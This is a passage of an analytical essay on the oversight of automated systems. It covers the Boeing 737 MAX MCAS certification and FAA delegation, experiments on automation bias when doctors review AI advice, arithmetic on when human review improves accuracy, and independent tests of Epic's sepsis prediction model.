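Investigators still disagree about how much each cause contributed. In its final report in 2022, the Ethiopian bureau attributed the crash to MCAS alone, as Flightradar24 reported, and American and French investigators took the unusual step of publishing separate comments. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2023) objected that the report covered human performance too little. Speed control was a problem on flight 302, and communication was a problem on flight 610. But the Lion Air captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s, and the crew that survived MCAS had an extra pilot. Certification should have ensured that ordinary crews like these could fly the aircraft safely.

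### A hazard rating that relied on the pilots

Certification begins with an estimate of the harm each failure would do. Under FAA guidance, a "major" failure should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "catastrophic" one no more than about once in a billion. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, so the rules did not require a second sensor.

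That rating depended on pilots recognising the problem and correcting it quickly. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that federal guidance assumed a response time of four seconds. The Indonesian investigators gave the figure as three seconds, a difference that may depend on whether one counts the time needed to notice the problem. They concluded, as quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, that the assumption proved incorrect, especially once MCAS activated repeatedly.

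Experiments on how well people monitor machines give general reasons to doubt such assumptions, but Boeing also had evidence about MCAS itself. In November 2012, more than three years before Boeing made MCAS stronger at low speeds, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". The finding appeared in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no sign that Boeing had shared it with the FAA, airlines or pilots, and the rules did not require the company to do so. One slow response cannot show how pilots respond on average, but it was a good reason to test more pilots before relying on all of them to respond quickly.

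Boeing also failed to repeat the relevant failure analysis after the 2016 redesign. Michael Teal, the engineer in charge of the MAX project, approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that the test pilot had struggled with it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that MCAS was never evaluated as "a complete and integrated function" in the documents submitted to the FAA.

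Pilots were supposed to be the safeguard against MCAS, but Boeing did not tell them about it. Hours after senior managers approved the system's redesign on 30 March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

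Boeing had a financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. The company wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training. If the FAA required such training, Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines entitled the airline to a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft, discounts that could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million in total. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact".

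### How Boeing's employees worked for the FAA

The FAA allows a manufacturer to carry out some certification tasks under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Selected employees, known at Boeing as authorised representatives, check designs against FAA requirements on the agency's behalf. They are supposed to question Boeing's work while depending on Boeing for their pay and careers.

Some of Boeing's representatives noticed the dangers. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative raised concerns about false angle readings and MCAS working against the pilot. Colleagues discounted these concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them reported it. Another agreed to the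 2013 plan for describing MCAS.

In a 2016 Boeing survey of its representatives, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The joint review also found undue pressure on the delegated staff. The survey does not show how often pressure changed a safety decision, and the House committee acknowledged that not every failure to inform the FAA broke a rule. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and some of its language is harsh, but these findings come largely from Boeing's own documents.

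The FAA made mistakes of its own. The joint review found that the agency was too little involved and knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's proposals properly. Some FAA managers had also overruled their technical experts in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for the 787. In a draft internal survey from 2020, 43% of the FAA employees who responded thought the agency delegated too much.

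Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House committee took two crashes of a compliant aircraft as proof that the regulations were flawed. The case also supports Leveson's argument that dangerous software often follows its requirements, because MCAS responded to the reading it received as Boeing had designed it to.

### Repairing the software and the law

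The MAX stayed on the ground for 20 months. In its review of the repaired aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor and MCAS's repeated commands as its first two safety issues. The new software compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps up, a threshold that the 21-degree error on flight 610 would have exceeded. MCAS may now act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and its total movement of the stabilizer must leave the pilot able to recover by pulling on the column. The FAA also required simulator training and a working warning for sensor disagreement.

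When two sensors disagree, comparing them shows that one is wrong but not which one, so the software has to stop using both. Losing both readings is acceptable for MCAS, which an aircraft rarely needs, but less satisfactory for other systems that use the same measurement. This is one reason European regulators pressed Boeing to add a third, calculated source.

Congress changed the certification process in December 2020 through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Several provisions correspond directly to what went wrong with MCAS:

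| Failure in the MAX case | Change in the 2020 law |
|---|---|
| The FAA did not understand what MCAS could do | Manufacturers must disclose how any system that changes an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command works and can fail |
| Nobody at the FAA tested the assumption about pilots' responses | The FAA must review assumptions about human behaviour before delegating approval of critical design features |
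| Delegated staff worked under pressure and did not alert the FAA | The FAA approves individual delegates, who may contact it directly, and supervisors who interfere face civil penalties |

The law also required an expert panel to examine safety culture at companies with delegated authority. Together these provisions keep delegation but give the FAA more information and the delegates more protection.

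The law barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern crew-alerting system, which ranks faults and helps pilots decide what to handle first. The 737 has never had one, and the FAA had earlier accepted Boeing's argument that installing it on the MAX would be impractical and expensive. Congress exempted two later versions of the MAX that missed the deadline. In return, it required Boeing to add the third angle measurement and a way to silence false stall warnings, including on MAX aircraft already in service. The FAA has since certified one of these versions, the MAX 10, according to CAPA's *Federal Aviation Administration Issues Certification for Boeing 737 MAX-10*.

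### Is delegation defensible?

Supporters of delegation cite the March 2019 Senate testimony of the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and an extra $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself. They also point out that a manufacturer's engineers know its designs better than any outsider, and that American airlines became much safer over the two decades before the crashes, while the FAA was delegating extensively. A committee appointed by the US Department of Transportation reviewed the MAX case and recommended in January 2020 that delegation continue.

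Insurance Journal (2019) reported the joint review's finding that the FAA had assigned "an inadequate number" of specialists to the MAX. An agency with too few experts to do the work may also have too few to supervise the people who do it, so the shortage is as much an argument for hiring specialists as for delegating.

The argument from expertise is stronger. Boeing's representatives identified the weakness in the sensor arrangement before the MAX carried passengers, and they worked more closely with the design than anyone at the FAA. But their knowledge didn't reach anyone with both the power and the incentive to demand a change. Moving all the certification work to the FAA would have removed the conflict of interest, but it might also have excluded the people who spotted the problem.

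A purely governmental process would not have been safe by default either, since FAA officials themselves approved the removal of MCAS from the manual. Delegation is much easier to defend for routine checks against settled requirements than for a new system whose safety depends on a guess about human behaviour, where the manufacturer profits if the guess is optimistic. The 2020 law makes roughly this distinction. Even the arrangement that failed gave an outside regulator the final say over the design. The EU's AI Act does not require this for the many AI providers that may assess their own systems.

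### What the FAA has returned to Boeing

MCAS passed type certification, which approves an aircraft's design. A separate airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA took over issuing all airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and, because of production faults, for the 787 in 2022. Throughout this period Boeing kept its wider authorisation to carry out delegated design work, which the FAA renewed for three years in 2025.

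In September 2025 the FAA and Boeing began taking weekly turns to issue airworthiness certificates. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reported on 17 July 2026 that Boeing would issue all the certificates for both models from the following week. The FAA explained that its inspectors and Boeing's had been reaching similar findings. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, said government inspectors could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production.

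Similar findings are encouraging, but two inspectors can agree because both have missed the same defect. An accident in January 2024 showed how this might happen. A panel blew off a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. The FAA was issuing the MAX's airworthiness certificates at the time, so government control of the final check did not prevent the failure. This supports Bedford's case for inspecting earlier, provided the FAA does put the inspectors in the factory.

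Oversight bodies had given reasons for caution before the FAA restored this authority. In February 2024 the expert panel created by the 2020 law found that Boeing had reorganised its delegated staff in ways that reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate, notably through decisions about pay and furloughs. In October 2024 the Transportation Department's inspector general judged that the FAA's processes for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems were ineffective. In its 2025 report on the lost fuselage panel, the NTSB blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight at Boeing, and listed ineffective FAA enforcement as a contributing factor.

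Boeing is increasing production while the FAA does fewer of the final checks itself. After the panel accident, the agency limited production of the MAX to 38 a month, and by the summer of 2026 it had raised the limit to 47. Having the FAA sign off on fewer finished aircraft does not necessarily make them less safe, but it makes the agency's work inside the factory more important, and the inspector general had found that work inadequate.

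## Experiments on whether people can catch a machine's errors

When Boeing rated the hazard of MCAS, it assumed that pilots would notice a wrong activation and correct it within seconds. Governments often make a similar assumption about officials who work with software. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings that call for people to oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the software's output. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines it.

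Green first finds that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. An official who approves everything satisfies a ban on solely automated decisions. Officials with real discretion often use it in the wrong cases. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently override a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were one exception, overriding many of their screening tool's errors. But the task is inherently hard, because an agency usually adopts software that predicts better than its staff and then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes.

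His second finding is that these policies make flawed software easier to adopt and move the blame for it to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The companies behind the system blamed its operators.

Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies that want to use algorithms for high-stakes decisions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to publish evidence that its staff can oversee it and that using it improves their decisions. The agency would test how people work with the algorithm, first with laypeople, because that is quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would use it. It would keep monitoring those professionals after adoption. The public or an elected body would have to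 approve the plan. In 2022 Green found no policy that required such tests in advance. The EU's AI Act has since made human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Much of Green's evidence comes from courts and policing, but researchers have run similar experiments in medicine. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested rating beside each image, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

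| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures may not apply directly to a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they attribute to AI. A real product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably lose their trust. The table also compares good advice with bad advice and has no results for radiologists working without advice, so part of each gap may come from the help that correct suggestions gave.

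A later experiment tracked readers' eyes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. They also looked at these cases less. This suggests that some readers never gathered the evidence that would have contradicted the AI. If so, telling them to trust their own judgement would not have helped much.

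Experience seems to protect against some errors more than others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated only 23% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% when they read the same scans without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, so the evidence that false alarms don't sway experts is tentative.

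Language models give advice in fluent prose, and doctors can choose whether to consult them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether training protects doctors from errors in that advice. The study recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual references. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

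Reviewers scored the quality of the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with faulty advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the loss on the three with errors was about twice as large. The trial shows that these physicians were still vulnerable to faulty advice after a course in critical evaluation. It had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether partly faulty advice is worse than none.

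### Keeping the skill to override

A reviewer also has to be able to do the job without the machine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and switched it on only on certain days. The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

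The rate was 28.4% in the three months before the software arrived. In the three months after, it was 22.4% in examinations without the software and 25.3% in examinations with it, still no better than before. Budzyń and colleagues suspected that doctors who got used to the software became less focused when it was off. They also suggested that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of such software by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

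But other changes could explain the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, so the number of examinations nearly doubled. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, noted that the data did not include how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Busier doctors who worked faster would have found fewer adenomas even if their skills had not faded. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, barely changed.

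A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software. After the software was withdrawn, their rate was 36.3%, which was not significantly different from the starting rate after adjustment.

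The Norwegian data on experienced doctors are hard to reconcile with a decline as large as the Polish one. Their odds of detection after the software was removed were 0.93 times the original odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), whereas the Polish estimate was 0.69. However, the trials used different measures, and the Norwegian doctors stopped using the software altogether, while the Polish doctors alternated between working with and without it. Lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy is therefore a plausible risk but not yet an established one.

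Attention can fade much faster than skill. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (2026) compared 1,700 examinations in Montreal by their place in the doctor's day. With computer-aided detection software, the adenoma detection rate was 49.9% in the first three examinations and 39.9% in later ones. Without it, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. The software's advantage disappeared after the first three examinations, possibly because the doctors grew tired of its alerts. A short test with fresh reviewers could therefore overstate how well they will do over a full shift.

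### Combining people and software

Correct advice may help often enough to make up for the harm that wrong advice does. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports each difference as Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the results, so that experiments with different scales can be compared. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

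People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the analysis used AI with the same accuracy, 73%, for different tasks. People scored 81% alone and 90% with AI when classifying photographs of birds. They scored 55% alone and 69% with AI when detecting fake hotel reviews, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, human review works best where the person is already better at the task than the software.

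In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and code 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Results varied widely in both analyses, so neither average can predict how a particular hospital's reviewers will perform.

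### When review makes results worse

Some simple arithmetic shows how a careful reviewer can lower accuracy. Suppose the software errs in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors, but also wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct outputs. Corrections add *ec* to the accuracy and wrong overrides subtract (1 − *e*)*f*, so:

change in accuracy = *ec* − (1 − *e*)*f*

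Suppose software errs 5% of the time, and a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors but overturns 3% of its correct outputs. In 10,000 cases, the software makes 500 errors, and the reviewer corrects 200 of them. The reviewer also makes 285 of the 9,500 correct outputs wrong. That leaves 585 errors, 85 more than with no review, so accuracy falls from 95% to 94.15%.

Review improves accuracy only if *c*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. As software improves, this becomes much harder to achieve:

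| Software's error rate | How many times larger *c* must be than *f* | Highest tolerable *f* if *c* is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 17.1% |
| 10% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |

The mammography experiment gives a rough illustration. The very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 45.5% of cases where the software's suggestion was wrong (*c*) and an incorrect rating in 17.7% of cases where it was right (*f*). At the software's 30% error rate in that experiment, their review would raise accuracy by about 1.3 percentage points, while the inexperienced radiologists' review would lower it by about 8.3 points. If the software erred only 5% of the time and the very experienced group behaved in the same way, their review would lower accuracy by more than 14 points.

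They would probably behave differently, because people defer more to a system that is usually right. Deference reduces both *f* and *c*, so the reviewer does less harm but catches fewer errors. Some of the wrong ratings would also have made no difference to the patient, since neighbouring categories on the scale can lead to the same care.

### Should doctors overrule software that outperforms them?

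This arithmetic supports restricting overrides wherever software is better than the experts, and medicine may be reaching that point. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced results, published in *Science*, for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, choose tests and debate the findings before settling on an answer. Park (2026) gives the main figures in the Korean outlet iNews24. On 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians scored 22% without reference material and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

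A doctor who replaced every answer with their own would lower accuracy on the journal cases from 83% to 36%. A doctor who replaced only some answers could do better. Suppose a doctor with references corrects 36% of the system's errors, which assumes that the cases the system gets wrong are no harder for the doctor than the rest. The formula then gives a break-even *f* of 7.4%, so review would improve accuracy only if the doctor wrongly rejected fewer than about one in 14 correct diagnoses.

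The study didn't measure how often doctors would do that, because it compared them with the system instead of asking them to check it. The physicians were also generalists, while in practice specialists or teams handle such cases. Park credits this objection to the news site TechCrunch. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the cases were simulated and did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study at a Boston hospital that should provide more evidence on this. For now, the results strongly suggest that the system diagnoses difficult cases better than an unaided generalist, but they are only weak evidence about what an override would do.

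Defenders of override reply that average accuracy is the wrong measure for a safety-critical system, because a few errors can cause most of the harm. The formula can account for this by weighting each kind of mistake. In the example above, the reviewer corrected 200 errors and created 285, so review is worthwhile if the average error corrected is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as the average error created. This could easily be true if the corrected errors are missed cancers and the new ones are unnecessary scans.

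The case for human oversight is stronger for novel errors, because software can fail in conditions that no test case covered. People are most useful in catching these errors when they have evidence that the software lacks, such as the pain patients felt when the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave them overdoses.

But rare errors are also harder to catch, because reviewers who almost never see one have little reason to keep looking closely, and the eye-tracking results suggest that many stop. The reply therefore justifies giving people the power to intervene, but it doesn't show that they should review every output.

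Designers can keep people's power to override a machine while limiting the harm from wrong overrides. One way is to let a person override freely in the safer direction, for example by stopping a radiation beam or ordering another test, but require a second opinion before anyone dismisses a warning. Wrong overrides then do less damage, so more of them are acceptable. This works only where one direction is clearly safer, which isn't the case when two patients need the same bed. Australia removed assessors' power to override its aged care assessment tool altogether.

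### Making reviewers better

One of several remedies meant to raise *c* without raising *f* is to have people record their own decision before they see the software's output. Green cites experiments in which this improved the joint result, and considers it promising enough to test further. It takes more time, since the person has to do the whole task, and people can still abandon a correct first answer. But it keeps their skills in use and leaves a record of how often the software changed their minds for the worse.

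Another approach is to show how uncertain the software is. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither displaying the AI's confidence nor explaining its output made a significant difference. The 2026 update found larger gains over people alone where the AI gave explanations, but this was an exploratory comparison across experiments that may have differed in other ways.

A randomised trial from June 2026 had a better result with warnings about each case. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors planted in three. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark, plus a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95%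 confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial does not show which part of the display helped. The traffic light's score was the average of ratings from three language models of different families, so the physicians were in effect getting a second opinion from other machines as well as a statement of uncertainty. Such models may detect an error planted by a researcher more easily than one they would all make themselves, so the benefit could be smaller with naturally occurring errors.

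Dratsch suggested a different approach to RSNA, the North American radiology society, saying that automation bias decreases when users feel accountable for their own decisions. Holding reviewers accountable could make them more careful, but, as Green warns, they may also take the blame for a system that someone else chose. Accountability is fairer if the institution is also responsible for giving reviewers enough time and information.

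Software and people can also divide the work so that each does the part they are better at. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis tested a division fixed in advance, too few to settle whether it works. The 2026 update found that some division of labour was associated with better results, but did not establish that it caused them.

Planting known errors among real cases helps measure reviewers and keep them alert. Airports do this by inserting images of fictional weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners check. Without planted errors, measuring *c* is slow. If software errs 5% of the time, 1,000 reviewed cases contain only about 50 errors. A reviewer who corrects 20 of them has an estimated *c* of 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 400 planted errors, the margin would be about 5 points.

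An agency could use this method to produce the evidence that Green wants. It would need to spread the planted errors thinly over many cases, because reviewers who meet an error in every third case will learn to expect them and look harder than usual. The planted errors would also have to resemble the software's real ones, and the agency would have to correct any that reviewers miss before they affect a patient.

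## A hospital sepsis alarm and independent testing after release

Measuring how well staff catch a program's errors is of little use if nobody has tested the program itself. Hundreds of American hospitals used an alarm for sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the patient's own organs, before outside researchers had published a large test of the alarm. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs resemble those of many other illnesses, so a reliable early warning would be valuable. Epic Systems, which supplies medical-record software to more than half of American hospitals, released the alarm, called the Epic Sepsis Model, in 2018.

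### From a score to an alert

The first version was a logistic regression, a formula that gives each item in a patient's record a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. Epic set the weights using records from three healthcare organisations. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that these records covered about 405,000 patient encounters.

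*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model gave each patient at the University of Michigan's hospital a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Epic suggested that hospitals set the alert threshold between 5 and 8, and a hospital committee chose 6. Staff could ignore the alert, so the model had only advisory authority.

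No regulator approved the model before its release. In 2016 Congress had exempted much decision-support software from medical device law, reasoning that clinicians would check its advice. The FDA did not publish its final interpretation of the exemption until 2022, four years after Epic released the model.

### The Michigan test

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They took the model's scores from 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, discarded those from after sepsis began, and checked which patients developed it (about 7%).

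| Measure | What it means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve (AUC) | Chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it | 0.63 |
| Sensitivity | Share of patients with sepsis who set off an alert | 33% |
| Specificity | Share of patients without sepsis who set off no alert | 83% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of alerted patients who had sepsis | 12% |
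| Alert rate | Share of all hospital stays with an alert | 18% |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. Epic's information sheet reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives Singh's two explanations for the gap between Epic's figures and the study's. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when. Singh criticised Epic for using a definition that mattered less to patients, but did not accuse it of a mistake in its analysis. Epic disputed the study.

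Out of 1,000 patients, 70 of whom develop sepsis, a model with this sensitivity and specificity would produce the following results:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 772 | 930 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

A nurse would have to check about eight alerted patients to find one with sepsis. An alert raises a patient's estimated risk of sepsis from 7% to about 13%, which may justify a second look but hardly treatment. The absence of an alert is even less informative, lowering that estimate only from 7% to just under 6%. Lowering the alert threshold would catch some of the 47 missed patients but would also produce more false alerts.

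False alerts on this scale weaken an alarm's authority, because staff who find nothing wrong with seven patients in a row have good reason to respond more slowly to the eighth alert. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, which it attributes to workload and alert fatigue as well as to the model. Automation bias may also lead to the opposite error, in which a busy doctor is reassured by the absence of an alert, although the model missed two-thirds of the cases.

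### Predicting what doctors already know

An alarm is most useful if it comes before anyone suspects sepsis. Kamran and colleagues tested the model for this on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They calculated its accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
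| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the alerts were right about as often as if the hospital had picked patients at random. One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as evidence of sepsis. When a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics, the score rises, so the model appears to predict what the doctor already suspected. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

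This test is hard because it leaves the model with less data on each patient and keeps obvious cases from improving its results. The results also come from one hospital. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside estimates of the first version's AUC have ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

A weak predictor may also speed up care by prompting people to act on what they half suspect. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes an experiment in which Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to have their alerts shown to staff or silenced. Patients whose alerts were shown got antibiotics sooner. Because the assignment was random, this is better evidence of a practical benefit than any AUC, but the experiment covered only one hospital's emergency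 department, where alerts also went to pharmacists.

### TREWS and the evidence on deaths

The best-known evidence that a sepsis alarm might save lives comes from a 2022 study by Roy Adams and colleagues of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. The study followed more than 590,000 patient encounters, as *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* notes, and analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

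The two figures imply that mortality was about 14.3% with a prompt response and 17.6% without one. If the prompt response caused the difference, it saved one life for every 30 patients who received it. But the study did not randomly assign clinicians to respond quickly or slowly. A ward with enough staff to confirm an alert promptly may also give better care in other ways, and a doctor who confirms one may have already suspected sepsis. Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients, but no adjustment can cover everything that affects how fast a doctor responds. The study also compared prompt responses with late or absent ones, so it does not show how many patients would have died without TREWS.

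Some of the researchers stood to gain from a good result. Suchi Saria, who led the development of TREWS and co-authored the study, founded Bayesian Health, the company that sells the system. This conflict of interest is a reason to want a randomised trial run by people with no stake in the product, though it doesn't make the finding false.

TREWS and Epic's model also differed in how they were developed and introduced. Nurses and intensive-care doctors helped to design TREWS. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes their involvement as a major reason for its better results, but notes that the two systems differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. A new alarm's benefit depends partly on how poorly the old one worked. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that, at one hospital, TREWS replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met a fixed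 set of criteria.

### What Epic changed

Epic's second version, released in 2022, replaced the single formula with many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that Epic now also trains the model on each hospital's own records and uses Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on suspected infection and failing organs. These changes address much of the Michigan team's criticism.

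Andrew Wong also led the largest outside test of the new version, which covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). For each system, the team found the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases, then counted how many alerts were right.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Score that catches 60% of cases | AUC | Alerts that were right |
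|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version still had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90.

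Most of the new version's alerts are still false. Among 1,000 Michigan patients, it would give about 25 true alerts and 163 false ones, and miss 16 cases. These figures leave out patients who already met the sepsis criteria in their first hour and had no blood count, because Epic advises against relying on early scores without one. The excluded patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the model caught there from 60% to about 42%.

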